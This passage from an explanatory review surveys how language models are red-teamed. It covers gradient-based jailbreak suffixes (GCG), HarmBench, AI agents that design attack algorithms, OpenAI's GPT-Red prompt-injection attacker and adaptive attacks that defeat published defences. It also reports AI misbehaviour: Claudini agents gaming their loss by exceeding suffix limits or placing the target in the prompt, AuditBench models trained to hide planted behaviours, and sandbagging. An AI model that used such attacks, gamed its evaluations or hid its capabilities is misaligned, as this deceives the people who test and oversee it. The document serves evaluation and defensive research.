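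|---|---|---|---|
| freezing | +1.2 | +1.5 | 6% |
| mild | −1.2 | −0.9 | 61% |
| warm | −2.4 | −1.2 | 82% |
| scorching | −6.0 | +1.5 | 6% |

When the starting word is "chilly", the gradient indicates that hotter weather makes a picnic more likely, so "scorching", the hottest word available, ranks first. But the exact check shows that "scorching" makes a picnic much less likely. If the shortlist has two words, the program also checks "warm" and correctly chooses it.

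An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. This makes it much less effective. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make models produce exact harmful strings, with the same number of checks per round. On the open model Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% and GCG on 57%.

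### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests, so that an attacker would not need a new search for each one. Their method lowers the total loss across several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. After a search with 25 requests, the suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

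The researchers also found suffixes that worked on several open models at once, then tried them on closed models, whose weights they didn't have. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and zero without a suffix. The attack may have transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT. Transfer is unreliable, since running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes work less well on other models, even though the loss on the original models didn't get worse.

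### Using a classifier as the goal

GCG needs a target text, but many different outputs can be harmful. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) replaces the target text with a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a reply is safe. The method searches for prompts that make this probability as low as possible.

To do this, the program has to trace how the prompt affects the model's reply and how the reply affects the classifier's score. It normally can't calculate a gradient for this, because the model picks a single token at each step. Wichers and colleagues replace each choice with an approximation called the Gumbel softmax, which produces a weighted mixture of tokens, usually with most of the weight on one. The prompt and the reply both consist of these mixtures, and the classifier scores the reply. The program can then adjust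 the weights in the prompt to lower the score. At the end, it keeps the token with the most weight at each position, which gives a prompt that someone could type.

The researchers tested this on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA model. They produced 200 prompts with each variant of the method and checked the results with a larger classifier that was not used in the search. The table shows the share of prompts that were unique and drew a reply that each classifier rated unsafe.

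| Variant | Classifier used in the search | Larger classifier, reading prompt and reply | Larger classifier, reading only the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 71% | 33% | 12% |
| With a penalty for unrealistic prompts | 94% | 86% | 62% |
| Search classifier sees only the reply | 24% | 42% | 57% |

The basic method was good at fooling the classifier, but often didn't get the model to say anything harmful. Some of the model's replies were harmless fragments, and the search sometimes succeeded because the prompt was so unpleasant that the classifier labeled the reply harmful. Several variants also drifted into German, possibly because the classifier was trained on less German and made more mistakes with it.

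Even so, 18% of the basic method's prompts drew unsafe replies from a version of LaMDA with extra safety training, compared with 1% for an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues then trained the original model to behave well on 224 prompts they had found. When they ran the basic search again, its success rate fell from 33% to 2%.

The experiments used six-token prompts and four-token replies during the search, and 15-token replies in the final test. Replies of this length are long enough for an insult but too short for useful instructions. In principle, the same method could test for skill if it used a classifier that recognised correct answers about virology. But the search would also turn up wrong answers that the classifier accepted as correct, so the classifier would have to be very hard to fool.

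### Inputs that no user could type

A search can also work directly on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, without converting the result back into text. In the toy model, the search could then try 2.9, even though no word has that number. This makes the search much easier because the program can follow the gradient in small steps.

Che and colleagues' experiments on unlearning included an embedding attack that needed 600 forward passes, which run the model, and 600 backward passes, which calculate gradients. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes but only 10 to 50 backward passes.

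Someone who can only type prompts can't use an embedding attack, so a successful one doesn't prove that a closed model's safeguards would fail in practice. It can still be a useful warning, because across the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues studied, embedding attacks tended to recover more hazardous knowledge from the models that were more vulnerable to text attacks.

### HarmBench

By early 2024, there were many automated attacks but no good way to compare them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier papers had measured success in at least nine ways. Changing just the length of the model's reply could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

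HarmBench was an attempt to standardise these tests. It contains 510 harmful behaviours on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation, and 110 of them involve an image. Each attack produces test cases for a behaviour, the target model writes up to 512 tokens in reply, and a classifier decides whether the reply exhibits the behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that succeed. Researchers may adjust their methods on 100 of the behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test.

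Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. GCG was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2, but it took about 20 minutes to produce one test case for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, producing one for each of the 400 text behaviours would take more than five days on one chip.

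Larger models within a family weren't consistently harder to attack. But Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found that, among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder for people to attack. The two studies used different models and attacks, so both could be right.

The researchers also trained a model against GCG, updating the attacks as the model changed. GCG succeeded on this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently, such as those where another language model writes the prompts. A developer that tests only with the attack it trained against, as Wichers and colleagues did, may therefore get too favourable a result.

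The models tested in HarmBench are long out of date, so its success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Its main finding is still a good reason to use several kinds of attack.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Researchers have proposed more than 30 variations on GCG and similar methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents invent better ones. The agents wrote programs that search for attack prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves.

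Each agent started with 33 existing methods and their results. It proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the loss and tried again. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether messages break a safety policy. The goal was to find suffixes that made it skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. The agents developed their methods on one request, and the researchers tested the results on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of them. In two separate runs, the best methods designed by agents succeeded on 75% and 80%.

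These figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best method from each run by its success rate on the same 40 requests. But they also reported the best of the existing methods, and a gap of 13 requests out of 40 is large.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. This time, the agents developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, using random token sequences as the target outputs. The best methods then made Meta-SecAlign-70B produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best existing method succeeded in 82% of cases after its settings were tuned automatically.

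Most of the improvement came from combining known tricks and adjusting their settings. The best Claude method in this second experiment was based on one that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them to single tokens. This approach has improved a lot since 2023, when Zou and colleagues found that a method based on token mixtures couldn't produce any of their exact harmful strings.

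The agents also cheated. When one Claude agent ran out of good ideas, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and tried many random starting points. This reduced the loss on the training example but didn't help on the held-out tests, which exposed the cheating.

*Claudini* argues that a defence isn't credible unless it survives attacks like these. That seems a reasonable standard for any developer that has the resources to run them, since the agents found weaknesses that existing attacks had missed. However, both targets are open models, and neither is among the most capable. The results don't show how often the same methods would succeed on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, where outsiders can't calculate the gradients. The paper also says its attacks aren't a step change in the strength of jailbreaks.

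### What a successful attack shows

In these tests, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B gave the wrong label to a request for help making a weapon, but it never explained how to make one. The 80% success rate is evidence about the safeguard, not about whether the model behind it could have answered the request.

The same is true, to a lesser extent, of most gradient-based attacks, because they search for an input that produces a specified output. If that output contains the dangerous information, the attacker must already have had it, and the search is answer forcing. Making a model write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" this way doesn't show that it knows the capital, because the same method might also make it write "Sydney". The experiments with random tokens are an extreme case, since there was nothing for the model to know.

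Zou and colleagues ran one experiment that forced exact strings and another that forced only the opening of an answer. In the second, the model supplied everything after the opening, so its answer could be evidence of a dangerous capability. But someone would need to check whether the answer was correct, and the usual ways of counting successes don't do this. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so fluent nonsense would count. HarmBench's classifier is better, but it deliberately counts a serious attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, so that a weak model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent. This makes sense for measuring safeguards, but a success by this standard doesn't show that the model has the skill.

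To measure skill, evaluators need to rule out answer forcing, for example by requiring a single attack to work on many questions. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. An attacker who can search for a different suffix for each question might force the right letter every time, even from a model that knows nothing. A single suffix could make the model always answer B, but that would score only about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread. Che and colleagues used this control in all their attacks.

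The control can fail if a universal prompt gets the model to use a test-taking trick, such as choosing the longest answer, which works fairly well on WMDP-Bio. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing questions on which such tricks don't work.

They can also reject any attack that contains the answer. In *Claudini*, an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that the input was longer than the target, so it started the search with the target already in the prompt. This achieved a very low loss without improving the search method. The researchers told the agent to stop and left the result out of their main comparison.

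Answers can leak in less obvious ways. BEAST, one of the attacks that Che and colleagues used, builds its text by continuing the prompt. It might have copied some of the answer options if they had come first, so the researchers put the attack between the question and the options, where the search had access only to the question. Leaks are harder to rule out when answers are long, because a suffix might hint at an answer without using any of its exact words. Evaluators could check for this by trying the same suffix on a model that never learned the subject. If that model also starts giving correct answers, the suffix is probably supplying them.

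### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no harmful input exists. The search can get stuck in a local optimum, where no single swap reduces the loss but a larger change would. For example, a model might produce the target only if the prompt contains the words "New York". If the prompt contains neither word, adding just one might not help, so the search would never add the other. The few new ideas that the agents in *Claudini* had were mostly ways to escape local optima, for example by replacing some tokens at random when the search stops making progress.

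The gradients can also be misleading. In the toy example, the exact check caught the mistake because "warm" was on the shortlist. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, the best swap may not be on the shortlist. A defence can make this worse by disrupting the gradients without removing the model's weaknesses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper cited by *Claudini*, described this problem in earlier defences against adversarial attacks. If gradient-based search fails but simpler attacks succeed, disrupted gradients are a likely explanation.

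Gradient-based search requires white-box access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have for closed models. The method of Wichers and colleagues also needs a classifier that it can calculate gradients through. Evaluators without the weights can search on an open model and hope that the attack transfers to the closed one, but a failed attack could then just mean that the two models differ.

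People who have a model's weights usually have an easier way to get harmful output than searching for prompts. As Wichers and colleagues point out, they can fine-tune an open model to produce it. Gradient-based search is therefore most useful to the developer of a closed model, who has the weights but wants to know what users without them could achieve with prompts alone. However, the prompts it finds may be unlike anything a person would write. When two of the researchers rated the prompts for coherence from 1 to 5, the basic method scored 1.73 and the version with the realism penalty scored only 2.29.

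Finally, many dangerous tasks have no suitable target text. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, what a model should do next depends on what it finds, so nobody could write out the right output in advance. The program also can't calculate gradients through a network of other computers. For such tasks, evaluators generally have to judge what the model did over the whole task. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents in *Agent Hacks Agents*, using an automated search that needs neither gradients nor a target text.

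### The five cases

If a model shows a capability openly, there is no reason to search for a special input to elicit it. A fixed test takes less work and gives more information about how good the model is.

Gradient-based search is most useful when a model refuses requests that would reveal a dangerous capability. It can find inputs that no human tester would think of, and a universal suffix is strong evidence that refusal training has failed across a range of requests. An expert or a reliable grader still needs to check the model's answers to establish that it has the capability.

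Gradient-based search is much less effective on suppressed capabilities. In experiments by Che and colleagues, input attacks usually recovered far less hazardous knowledge than changes to the model did. A developer that relied on this method could easily conclude that a capability had been removed when it had only been suppressed.

Gradient-based search might also reveal a capability that a model is withholding. An evaluator could search for one suffix that improves the model's answers to some questions, then see whether the same suffix sharply raises its score on others. But none of the experiments described here tried this on a model that was deliberately hiding a skill. One difficulty is that a string of gibberish at the end of a question is a strong hint that the question is a test.

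The gains seem modest for under-elicited capabilities. The best of the five input attacks raised the score of the original Llama model, before any unlearning, from 0.70 to 0.75. A better prompt can help a model use what it knows, but it can't replace a missing tool or give the model more time to work.

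## Trained attacker models, and how people and machines compare

A language model can attack another model without seeing its weights. It writes a prompt in ordinary language, reads the reply and tries something else, much as a human red-teamer does. Researchers can also train the attacker to get better at this.

### Learning to attack

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, is an early example of red-teaming with an attacker model. In the basic design, as described in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and an evaluator judges whether each answer is a failure. The simplest approach is to have the attacker write a great many prompts and keep the ones that work. The attacker can also learn from the evaluator's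 judgements, either by training on successful prompts or through reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack succeeds.

An attacker trained this way learns only what its evaluator rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that most trained attackers depend on a content safety classifier for this reward. Such an attacker might learn only to provoke swearing, even if the classifier can recognise many other kinds of harm. Most of these classifiers were also trained on few examples of newer problems, such as an AI agent leaking private data.

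Their alternative starts with a goal in plain words, such as getting the target to write malware. A large model turns the goal into specific examples and a list of points for a judge model to check. The researchers used the judge's assessments to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as an attacker. It became better at attacking than it had been before this training, even for goals it hadn't practised.

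### Why attackers settle on one style

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an attacker for succeeding, not for finding something new. Suppose an attacker knows two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 50%. If it alternates between them, it succeeds 55% of the time, so it does better by using only the first. After enough training, it may stop using the second trick, which researchers call mode collapse, and the testers may never learn about the weakness that trick exploits.

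OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that are ineffective. Rewarding novelty alone wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can produce countless new prompts that don't work.

Training an attacker model against several targets can help it keep more than one trick. Suppose one trick works 60% of the time on target A and 10% on target B, while another works 10% of the time on A and 50% on B. If the attacker faces each target half the time, it succeeds 35% of the time using only the first trick, 30% using only the second, and 55% using the better trick for each target. Training therefore rewards it for keeping both tricks and working out which target it is facing.

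### GPT-Red

OpenAI used this idea in GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GPT-Red* as the largest published use of reinforcement learning for safety. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it does for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

GPT-Red mostly practises prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to look something up on the web, and GPT-Red might be allowed to change one of the search results. It succeeds if the agent follows the instructions planted there, perhaps by sending simulated private data to an outsider. OpenAI calls the agent under attack the defender. A round of training works like this:

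1. The training program chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and the place where GPT-Red can insert it.
2. GPT-Red sees limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original text it can change. It drafts attacks and tries them on the defender a limited number of times.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
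4. The defender meets the final attack while working on its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round begins.

This arrangement, in which two sides improve by competing with each other, is called self-play. As the defenders learn to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

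GPT-Red never has access to the defender's weights or gradients, but it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's output tokens. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, though Charnock and colleagues would count access to the probabilities as grey-box.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against a fixed defender also made collapse more likely, and produced an attacker that did well against that defender but worse against others.

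OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths. To check whether this worked, the researchers trained an early version against nine defenders and tried each successful attack on the defenders it wasn't written for. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit the weaknesses of particular models. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks comes mostly from researchers reading them.

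### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers tried to plant instructions that AI agents would follow. The researchers removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

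The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, the model they had trained GPT-Red from. It did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could test attacks on the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its lead over people came partly from its training and partly from being able to test attacks on the target.

The 13% describes the entries to one competition, so it isn't a limit on what people can do. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in every way, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

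People may also find the same attacks as trained attacker models. OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-Red had discovered a new type of attack, which imitates the target's own written reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that another team developed a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning hackathon entry. OpenAI says GPT-Red found it before the other team publicly described theirs.

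GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that take several turns of conversation or use images, and it has had less training on both. Human attackers would have little trouble with conversation. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues found that people attacking over several turns could get past defences that had held up well against automated single-prompt attacks.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that its attacks can work outside the training environment, although the simulation closely resembled the real system.

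None of this required the target to have a dangerous skill. An agent that can change a price for its owner can also change it for an attacker, and it fails by following the wrong person's instructions. GPT-Red therefore mainly tests a safeguard, the target's resistance to planted instructions. It was also trained to get forbidden answers about biology, chemistry and hacking, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less of this training.

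### The low rates for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded less than 4% of the time. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave quite different results.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, where the user's own message tries to override higher-priority instructions | 0.05% |
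| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23%, compared with over 90% for GPT-5 |
| Attacks and kinds of task held out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI, and the figures for the strongest attacks come from MIT Technology Review. The rates are compatible because each describes a different set of attacks. For example, GPT-5.6 trained on the less successful half of a group of GPT-Red's attacks, and the set held out of training included the more successful half.

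OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 against this attacker, so its resistance may carry over only partly to attacks that work differently, as with the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. OpenAI partly addressed this by keeping some data and all agentic coding tasks out of the training, but new attacks on GPT-5.6 by people or a different trained attacker would provide stronger evidence.

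The under-4% figure could overstate the danger in one way, because the test left out the other protections around OpenAI's products, which might have stopped some of the successful attacks.

### Defences that had looked strong

The human attacks from the competition were a static test, because nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading static tests can be. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero in the original evaluations, which used fixed sets of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't designed against that defence.

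The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient-based attacker was GCG, which they tried on only one defence. They consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.
- The reinforcement learning attacker started as a model with no safety training. It had five attempts per session, saw the target's answer and a score after each, and learned from many sessions.
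- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The search results for filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Attack success rate |
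|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text to the prompt | Reinforcement learning / gradient | 98% / 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to filter text | Search | 90% to 94% |
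| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to filter text | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The reinforcement learning attacker also got past the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, in every case. That test measured how well the target performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

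Some static tests were even worse than these comparisons suggest. The search and human attackers worked on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents that comes with its own static attacks. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search attacker 75%. Testers who used only the static attack could therefore have added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and reported that it stopped every attack.

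The filters also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Protect AI cut the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, while the search attacker still succeeded 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

These results don't show which of the four attackers is best. The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work on each defence, so the gradient method's 96% and the search method's 71% were measured on different problems.

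### People against automated search

Human attackers and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this compares a large group of people with essentially one run of the program, and Nasr and colleagues think search would benefit a lot from several independent runs.

Comparing search with individual people is fairer, though not perfectly so, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse than search.

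The results of the same competition are very different when counted by submission. In the scenarios with defences, 0.0% to 43.7% of submissions succeeded, depending on the defence and the model. These figures also reflect stricter scoring, because the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

Some of the success rates per submission are odd. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Prizes for the shortest successful prompt gave participants a reason to keep submitting variations of an attack that already worked. They may have done this more in some challenges than in others.

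Wei and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for machines. Their automated system found 47 failures, while manual experts found only 12 with the same number of queries. This is weak evidence about red-teaming in general, because the study covered one model and the researchers used their own detection system, which was right 89% of the time. Giving both sides the same number of queries also favours the machine, since people work more slowly but may think harder about each attempt.

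People and machines can also work together, with people supplying ideas and machines doing the repetitive work. According to MIT Technology Review, when human red-teamers find a new attack, OpenAI can give it to GPT-Red and have it look for variations.

### Auditing without a known goal

Most of these attackers were trying to elicit a behaviour chosen in advance. But someone auditing a new model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. To study this problem, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

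The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. In a post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% to 2% for the models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

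An automated investigator using Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if a grading model judged any guess correct, which is a generous standard.

The investigator could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the extra tools.

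| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues a piece of text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, where the investigator chooses the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
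| Reports from Anthropic's Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another model that wrote many different inputs for the tool and returned all the results. The tools barely helped without this model, partly because the investigator didn't use them properly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

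Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, and investigators that read Petri's reports spent less time exploring for themselves. They found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the reports. But they more often caught models agreeing with users' mistakes, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The gain was much larger for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 14 with a tool that describes a model's internal signals in words. It found the behaviour in 15 runs using text completion with a helper,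 which gives no access to those signals.

The average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may be of little use on another.

The models may still be easier to audit than ones that develop bad behaviour on their own, because narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces. The main results also depend on one base model and one investigator, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the tools. All 14 behaviours are propensities, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would find a dangerous skill.

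### Why the rates can't be pooled

The table shows why we can't average these results to find out whether people or machines are better at red-teaming.

| Comparison | Target | How the two sides worked | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Competition entries, against an attacker that could test its attacks first | 13% of scenarios | 84% of scenarios |
| Nasr and colleagues | Several models, with and without defences | Many people counted together, against one search of up to 800 queries | 100% of scenarios | 69% of scenarios |
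| Wei and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | The same number of queries | 12 failures | 47 failures |

The two human percentages average 56.5%, but this figure doesn't describe any group of people attacking any particular model. The targets differed in how well they resisted attacks, and the attackers had different numbers of attempts.

As with fixed tests, repeated attempts can make an unlikely success likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is more than 99%. A group can therefore easily succeed in every scenario even if nearly all of its submissions fail.

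The graders also differed, and attackers can learn to exploit them. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender's instructions banned special symbols. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker raised its score against one defence by repeating a phrase many times, since models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded only by fooling the scoring system.

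Despite these differences, the experiments show that feedback helps attackers. GPT-5.5 became a much better attacker when it could test its attacks, and adaptive attacks defeated defences that had stopped most static ones. Wallace and colleagues also compared attackers that made the same number of queries. The attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made each attempt independently, especially with many queries.

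The experiments mostly measure safeguards and propensities, so they don't show whether people or machines would be better at finding out what a model knows about, say, growing viruses.

### Does the attacker have to be as capable as its target?

An attacker may not need to match its target to get past a safeguard, because it only has to find one weakness. Padmakumar and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter attacker on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and on a model of its own size. Training made the attacker more effective, but the size difference is small, so the result is only weak evidence about larger ones.

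A target's safety training may protect it more than its general ability does. With no added defence, the search attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 75% against GPT-5 Mini, a small version of GPT-5.

Training a model to attack also helps. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. The two models did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, so the difference came from its extra training.

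An attacker model could still struggle against a much more capable target, which might detect a clumsy attack or do work that the attacker can't follow. None of these experiments varied the general ability of the attacker and the target separately, so they don't show how large a gap an attacker can overcome.

Testing for a dangerous capability is harder because, as in manual red-teaming, someone has to judge the answers. The attacker doesn't need expertise in the subject if the evaluators have an answer key, a human expert or a judge model that is accurate enough on the subject.

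### The five cases

If a model shows a capability openly, evaluators don't need to train an attacker to reveal it. They would do better to spend the effort on harder questions or better tools for the model.

Trained attackers are well suited to finding capabilities that a model has but refuses to use, because they can try many approaches in ordinary language without access to the model's weights. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to get forbidden answers, the company rejected attacks that already contained the harmful content and only asked for a superficial change, such as a translation. This rules out the most obvious kind of answer forcing. The reward depended on how close the answer came to a maximally harmful one, but a convincing wrong answer might also score well, so an expert would still need to check the answers.

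The evidence on suppressed capabilities is less clear. The reinforcement learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues had a 100% success rate against circuit breaking on HarmBench, whereas input attacks barely worked against circuit breaking in the experiments by Che and colleagues. But HarmBench doesn't require correct answers, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge. A trained attacker might recover more than the attacks Che and colleagues used, but showing this would require a test that checks whether answers are correct, such as WMDP-Bio.

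AuditBench is the closest evidence on withheld capabilities, although none of its models was hiding a skill from testers. With its hardest models, the investigator failed to identify the hidden behaviour in more than three quarters of runs, even with ten guesses per run. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which human teams could not identify sandbagging models through black-box access alone.

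GPT-Red shows that a test can greatly underestimate a model's capability when it under-elicits it. When GPT-5.5 had to write an attack without testing it first, it seemed about as good at prompt injection as the people in the competition. It did much better with a tool for testing its attacks, and better still after the training that turned it into GPT-Red.

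## Fine-tuning as a test for withheld capabilities

A model that fails a test on purpose can look like one that doesn't know the answers, however clever the questions are. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can also train it on the task and test it again.

Fine-tuning may reveal capabilities that questioning misses because it doesn't rely on the model to give its best answers. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely. For example, a model might get virology questions wrong because it reasons, in effect, that it should look harmless during a test. That reasoning makes the right answers less likely, so training on right answers should weaken it.

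### How a model might come to sandbag

A model might sandbag for strategic reasons, such as avoiding retraining or extra safeguards. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. Sandbagging could also happen by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that a model could end up hiding a skill after shallow unlearning, or after training that stops it from refusing openly but not from quietly giving bad answers.

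Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model had a skill that ordinary prompts failed to bring out, so most experiments use models deliberately built to underperform. This lets researchers check their methods against a known answer, but a model that learned to sandbag on its own might behave differently.

### Three kinds of test

*When can we trust model evaluations?* sorts tests of a model's behaviour by the training they involve and sets out what must be true for each kind to be trustworthy.

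The simplest kind of evaluation gives the model a task without training it on that task. Most fixed tests work this way. Such evaluations can be trusted only if the model isn't gaming the test, that is, choosing its answers to mislead the evaluators. Making the test more realistic may not be enough. In an example that Hubinger takes from Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. Nobody knows the factors, so no evaluator can include them in a test, but the model could easily check them by multiplying. The model would therefore behave well in any test, however realistic.

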